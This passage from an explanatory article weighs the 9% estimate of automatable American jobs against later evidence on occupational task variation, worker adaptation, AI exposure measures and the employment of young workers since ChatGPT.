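If the 9% estimate is right, machines could technically do about one American job in eleven, but that does not mean one worker in eleven will become unemployed. Arntz and colleagues give three reasons in their 2019 chapter: firms adopt technology slowly, workers change their tasks, and technology creates jobs as well as removing them.

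### From technical potential to jobs

Some of the evidence that firms adopt new technology slowly comes from the history of electricity. About half of American factories still had no electric power thirty years after the polyphase system, the basis of modern power grids, became available. Cost is one cause of such delays. A firm gains from a machine only if the machine does a task more cheaply than a worker, so low wages can protect a job that is technically easy to automate. Firms also have to reorganise the work and find people who can run the new equipment.

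Generative AI is spreading faster than electricity did. In 2025, about three years after the release of ChatGPT, 24% of German establishments used it, 9% planned to and 67% did neither, according to *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026), a chart from Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB). Arntz, who became the IAB's vice director in January 2025, reported with two colleagues in a November 2026 IAB article that the share of firms using AI had almost quadrupled since 2024, with large differences by firm size. But starting to use a chatbot takes far less investment than rewiring a factory, so these figures do not show how many firms have reorganised their work around AI.

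Arntz and colleagues base their argument about changing tasks on Spitz-Oener's finding that routine work declined mostly within occupations. In Germany between 1979 and 1999, shifts between occupations accounted for less than 1% of the decline in routine cognitive tasks, such as bookkeeping.

This does not prove that the same people learned the new tasks, since firms may have replaced some workers with recruits who had different training. A study by Janssen and Mohrenweiser, which the chapter also discusses, comes closer to showing that they did. It followed German machinists who had finished their apprenticeships just before computer-controlled machines entered the curriculum. Only those who had to leave the occupation did worse, which suggests that the others learned to use the machines at work.

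Technology can create jobs by lowering prices, which raises demand, and by giving people new tasks to do. Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn estimated that computerisation removed 1.64 million jobs in the European Union between 1999 and 2010 but still produced a net gain of 1.79 million, which implies that it created about 3.4 million. Arnold and colleagues note that the gain is larger if the owners of capital spend their income within Europe.

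New jobs do not always make up for the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1993 and 2007, each additional industrial robot per 1,000 American workers lowered the share of the population with jobs by 0.2 percentage points.

These findings concern older technologies. Arntz and colleagues simulated the effects of German firms' investment plans for 2016 to 2021 and predicted a 1.8% rise in employment. The gain from the newest equipment came from the extra staff firms needed to introduce it. The researchers thought this effect would probably change as the technology matured.

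Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn also warn that low-skilled workers are the most exposed to automation, and that their prospects may worsen if the remaining tasks become more demanding. Between the mid-1980s and the 2000s, by contrast, computers mostly displaced middle-skilled workers in routine jobs. Arnold and colleagues report that low-skilled workers in Germany see less need for further training than other groups. But the size of the gap in exposure between skill groups is uncertain, because the model behind the 9% estimate uses education as an input.

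### Employment in high-risk occupations

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's ratings, from which Arntz and colleagues derived the 9% estimate, with changes in employment in 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and by 10.9% in the others. Because many things besides technology affect employment, Coelli and Borland tested only whether the ratings helped to explain which occupations grew faster.

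The table shows the estimated difference in growth between an occupation with an automation potential of 100% and one with 0%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if ratings and growth were unrelated.

| What the regression accounts for besides the rating | Difference in growth | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6.6 points | 0.006 |
| Type of work (routine or non-routine, cognitive or manual) | −2.7 points | 0.345 |
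| An index of how routine the tasks are | −1.6 points | 0.704 |

On their own, the ratings have some power to predict employment growth, but most of it disappears once the regression accounts for routine work. Employment in routine cognitive occupations, mainly office and sales work, grew by only about 1%, compared with 11% to 12% in the other three types of occupation. The type of work alone explains 8.2% of the variation in growth, and adding the ratings raises this to 8.4%.

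The ratings overlap heavily with the older categories. About 81% of routine cognitive employment counts as high risk, compared with 12% of non-routine cognitive employment. This makes the effects of the ratings and the categories hard to separate, so the test cannot rule out a modest contribution from the ratings. Some ratings were badly wrong. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high risk, but the number of aides grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years.

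Coelli and Borland tested the occupation ratings used to calculate the 9% estimate, not the estimate itself. The estimate depends on differences between workers in the same occupation, which employment statistics do not record. If many workers in high-risk occupations do things that machines cannot, as Arntz and colleagues argue, ratings of whole occupations should predict employment poorly.

The result does not support the 9% either. Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's ratings, so if those ratings are wrong about which kinds of work machines can do, reports from individual workers cannot correct the mistake. Five years is also a short time for firms to adopt what is technically possible.

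Georgieff and Milanez found a larger gap in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021), which covers 21 countries and 38 occupational groups from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. This simple comparison does not show whether the ratings add anything to what is already known about routine work. Every country gained jobs overall, and Raphaela Hyee of the OECD notes that employment did not grow more slowly in countries with a higher automation risk in 2012.

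Georgieff and Milanez's results partly support the warning about low-skilled workers. People with little education became even more concentrated in high-risk occupations. But their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other groups, largely because there were fewer of them.

### Judgments from 2013 and AI in 2026

The 9% estimate combines expert judgments from 2013 with task reports from 2011 and 2012. Frey and Osborne expected the engineering bottlenecks to last another decade or two, and more than a decade has passed since.

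Programming is among the tasks that most reduce a job's automation potential in Arntz and colleagues' model. Yet AI performance on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*), and models have improved a great deal since.

For a rough estimate of the effect on one worker, suppose she does ten of the listed tasks equally often, including programming, and has an automation potential of 60%. Programming then makes up 10% of her task total and lowers her index by 0.45. Without that reduction, her automation potential would be 70%, which would put her in the high-risk group. A real update would need new expert ratings, which would also change the other coefficients.

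The 2013 judgments may also overstate how automatable some jobs are. Frey and Osborne labelled dishwashers, fast-food cooks and parking lot attendants as fully automatable, but language models cannot do the physical part of those jobs. Meanwhile, AI has advanced especially fast in programming and work with text, which Arntz and colleagues modelled as hard to automate. The ranking of jobs may therefore be even more out of date than the 9 percent total.

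A second round of PIAAC interviews in 2022 and 2023 provides newer task reports. But an estimate that applied the old coefficients to them would still rely on the 2013 judgments.

### Newer evidence for the argument

The argument that people in the same occupation do different work does not depend on the 9% estimate, and it has held up better. In *Training, Automation, and Wages*, Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) calculated an automation risk for each of 91,470 workers in 37 countries. They applied task weights from Nedelkoska and Quintini's 2018 OECD study to the workers' PIAAC answers. Unlike Arntz and colleagues, they did not include education, sex or income.

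The average risk of automation was 46%. The average ranged across occupations from less than a third for production and services managers to 61% for food preparation assistants, but one in twenty of these assistants had a risk as low as the average manager's.

Falck and colleagues also provide evidence on Coelli and Borland's complaint that PIAAC's broad groups mix different occupations. In countries that report detailed occupations, the standard deviation of risk within an occupation averaged 16.9 percentage points. Within the broad groups it averaged 16.7, so mixing occupations does not seem to account for most of the spread. Some of the spread could still come from workers interpreting the questions differently.

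The study also supports the claim that workers can adapt. People who had received job training in the previous year had an automation risk 4.7 percentage points lower than similar workers in the same occupation who had not. Employers may tend to train people whose work is already harder to automate, but the result held in German data that accounted for each person's risk about three and a half years earlier. The weights are still derived from Frey and Osborne's 70 labels, so the study is stronger evidence that risk varies within occupations than that the estimated level of risk is correct.

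Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, avoid those labels. They start from a 2021 index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The index scores human abilities, such as memorisation and written comprehension, by their connection to ten areas of AI, including language modelling and image recognition. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate how answers to 18 PIAAC questions relate to these abilities in American occupations. They then use the answers to score individual workers in 53 countries, drawing on similar surveys where PIAAC has no data.

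Data for 13 high-income countries allow a comparison of the 2010s with 2022 and 2023. Average exposure rose in every country except Hungary. Most of the rise reflects greater computer use and other changes within occupations, and changes in the mix of occupations explain little of it. These occupations are again broad groups, so a shift from one detailed occupation to another in the same group counts as a change in tasks.

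Exposure measures how relevant AI is to a job, not whether AI could do it. This research therefore does not update the 9%, but it complicates the warning about low-skilled workers. Within the same occupational group, workers with higher education score 0.40 American standard deviations higher on exposure than those with only primary education. Clerical workers consistently have the highest exposure, in both rich and poor countries. Educated workers may therefore face more change from AI than low-skilled workers, though the index does not distinguish between AI that replaces people and AI that helps them.

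In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model what happens to workers when a machine takes over part of their job. They assume each occupation is a bundle of tasks, all of which the worker must do. To measure the bundles, they grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time people in each occupation spend on each category. A single category takes up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations.

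In this model, when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends proportionally more time on the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk spends 40% of the week processing records, 30% serving customers and 30% coordinating colleagues. If a machine takes over all the record processing, the clerk spends half the week on each of the other two tasks.

The clerk still has a job, but the effect on pay depends on the clerk's skills. Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from wages and job histories in a long-running American survey, then simulated automation by language models. In the simulation, workers who were especially good at processing information left office and administrative occupations and earned less, while those who were better at customer service or coordination stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who could enter these occupations now that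 they no longer needed to be good at the automated tasks.

These results depend on the assumption that the remaining tasks stay together. If firms can divide them among fewer people, some jobs will disappear. Osborne and Frey similarly argued that firms can simplify work to suit a machine. The model supports the idea that automating one task need not end a job, but it gives everyone in an occupation the same mix of tasks, so it provides no new evidence that people in the same occupation do different tasks.

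### Employment since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, an American payroll company, to track 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, reports worse outcomes for the youngest workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them,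 rather than because more of them left or were dismissed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But it kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. A policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

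Arntz has been more reassuring. In October 2026, she, Dinelli and Schlenker published an article for the IAB on whether AI is a job killer for people starting their careers. They answered in the title with "Entwarnung mit Vorbehalt" (an all-clear with a reservation).

None of this can confirm or refute the 9% estimate. Overall employment could keep growing even if machines could do far more than 9% of jobs, because firms may be slow to use them or workers may move to other tasks. Employment of young people could fall even if AI could not fully do any of their jobs, since experienced staff might use it to do junior work themselves.

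The age gap is more relevant to the argument about differences within occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure exposure by occupation, so a new programmer and a veteran get the same score, yet employment has changed differently for younger and older workers. They suggest that AI replaces the written knowledge taught in formal education more easily than the knowledge people gain from experience. If junior and senior workers do different tasks, the gap would be an example of the variation that Arntz and colleagues described. But payroll records do not show what people do at work, and the gap may instead exist because firms find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss experienced staff.
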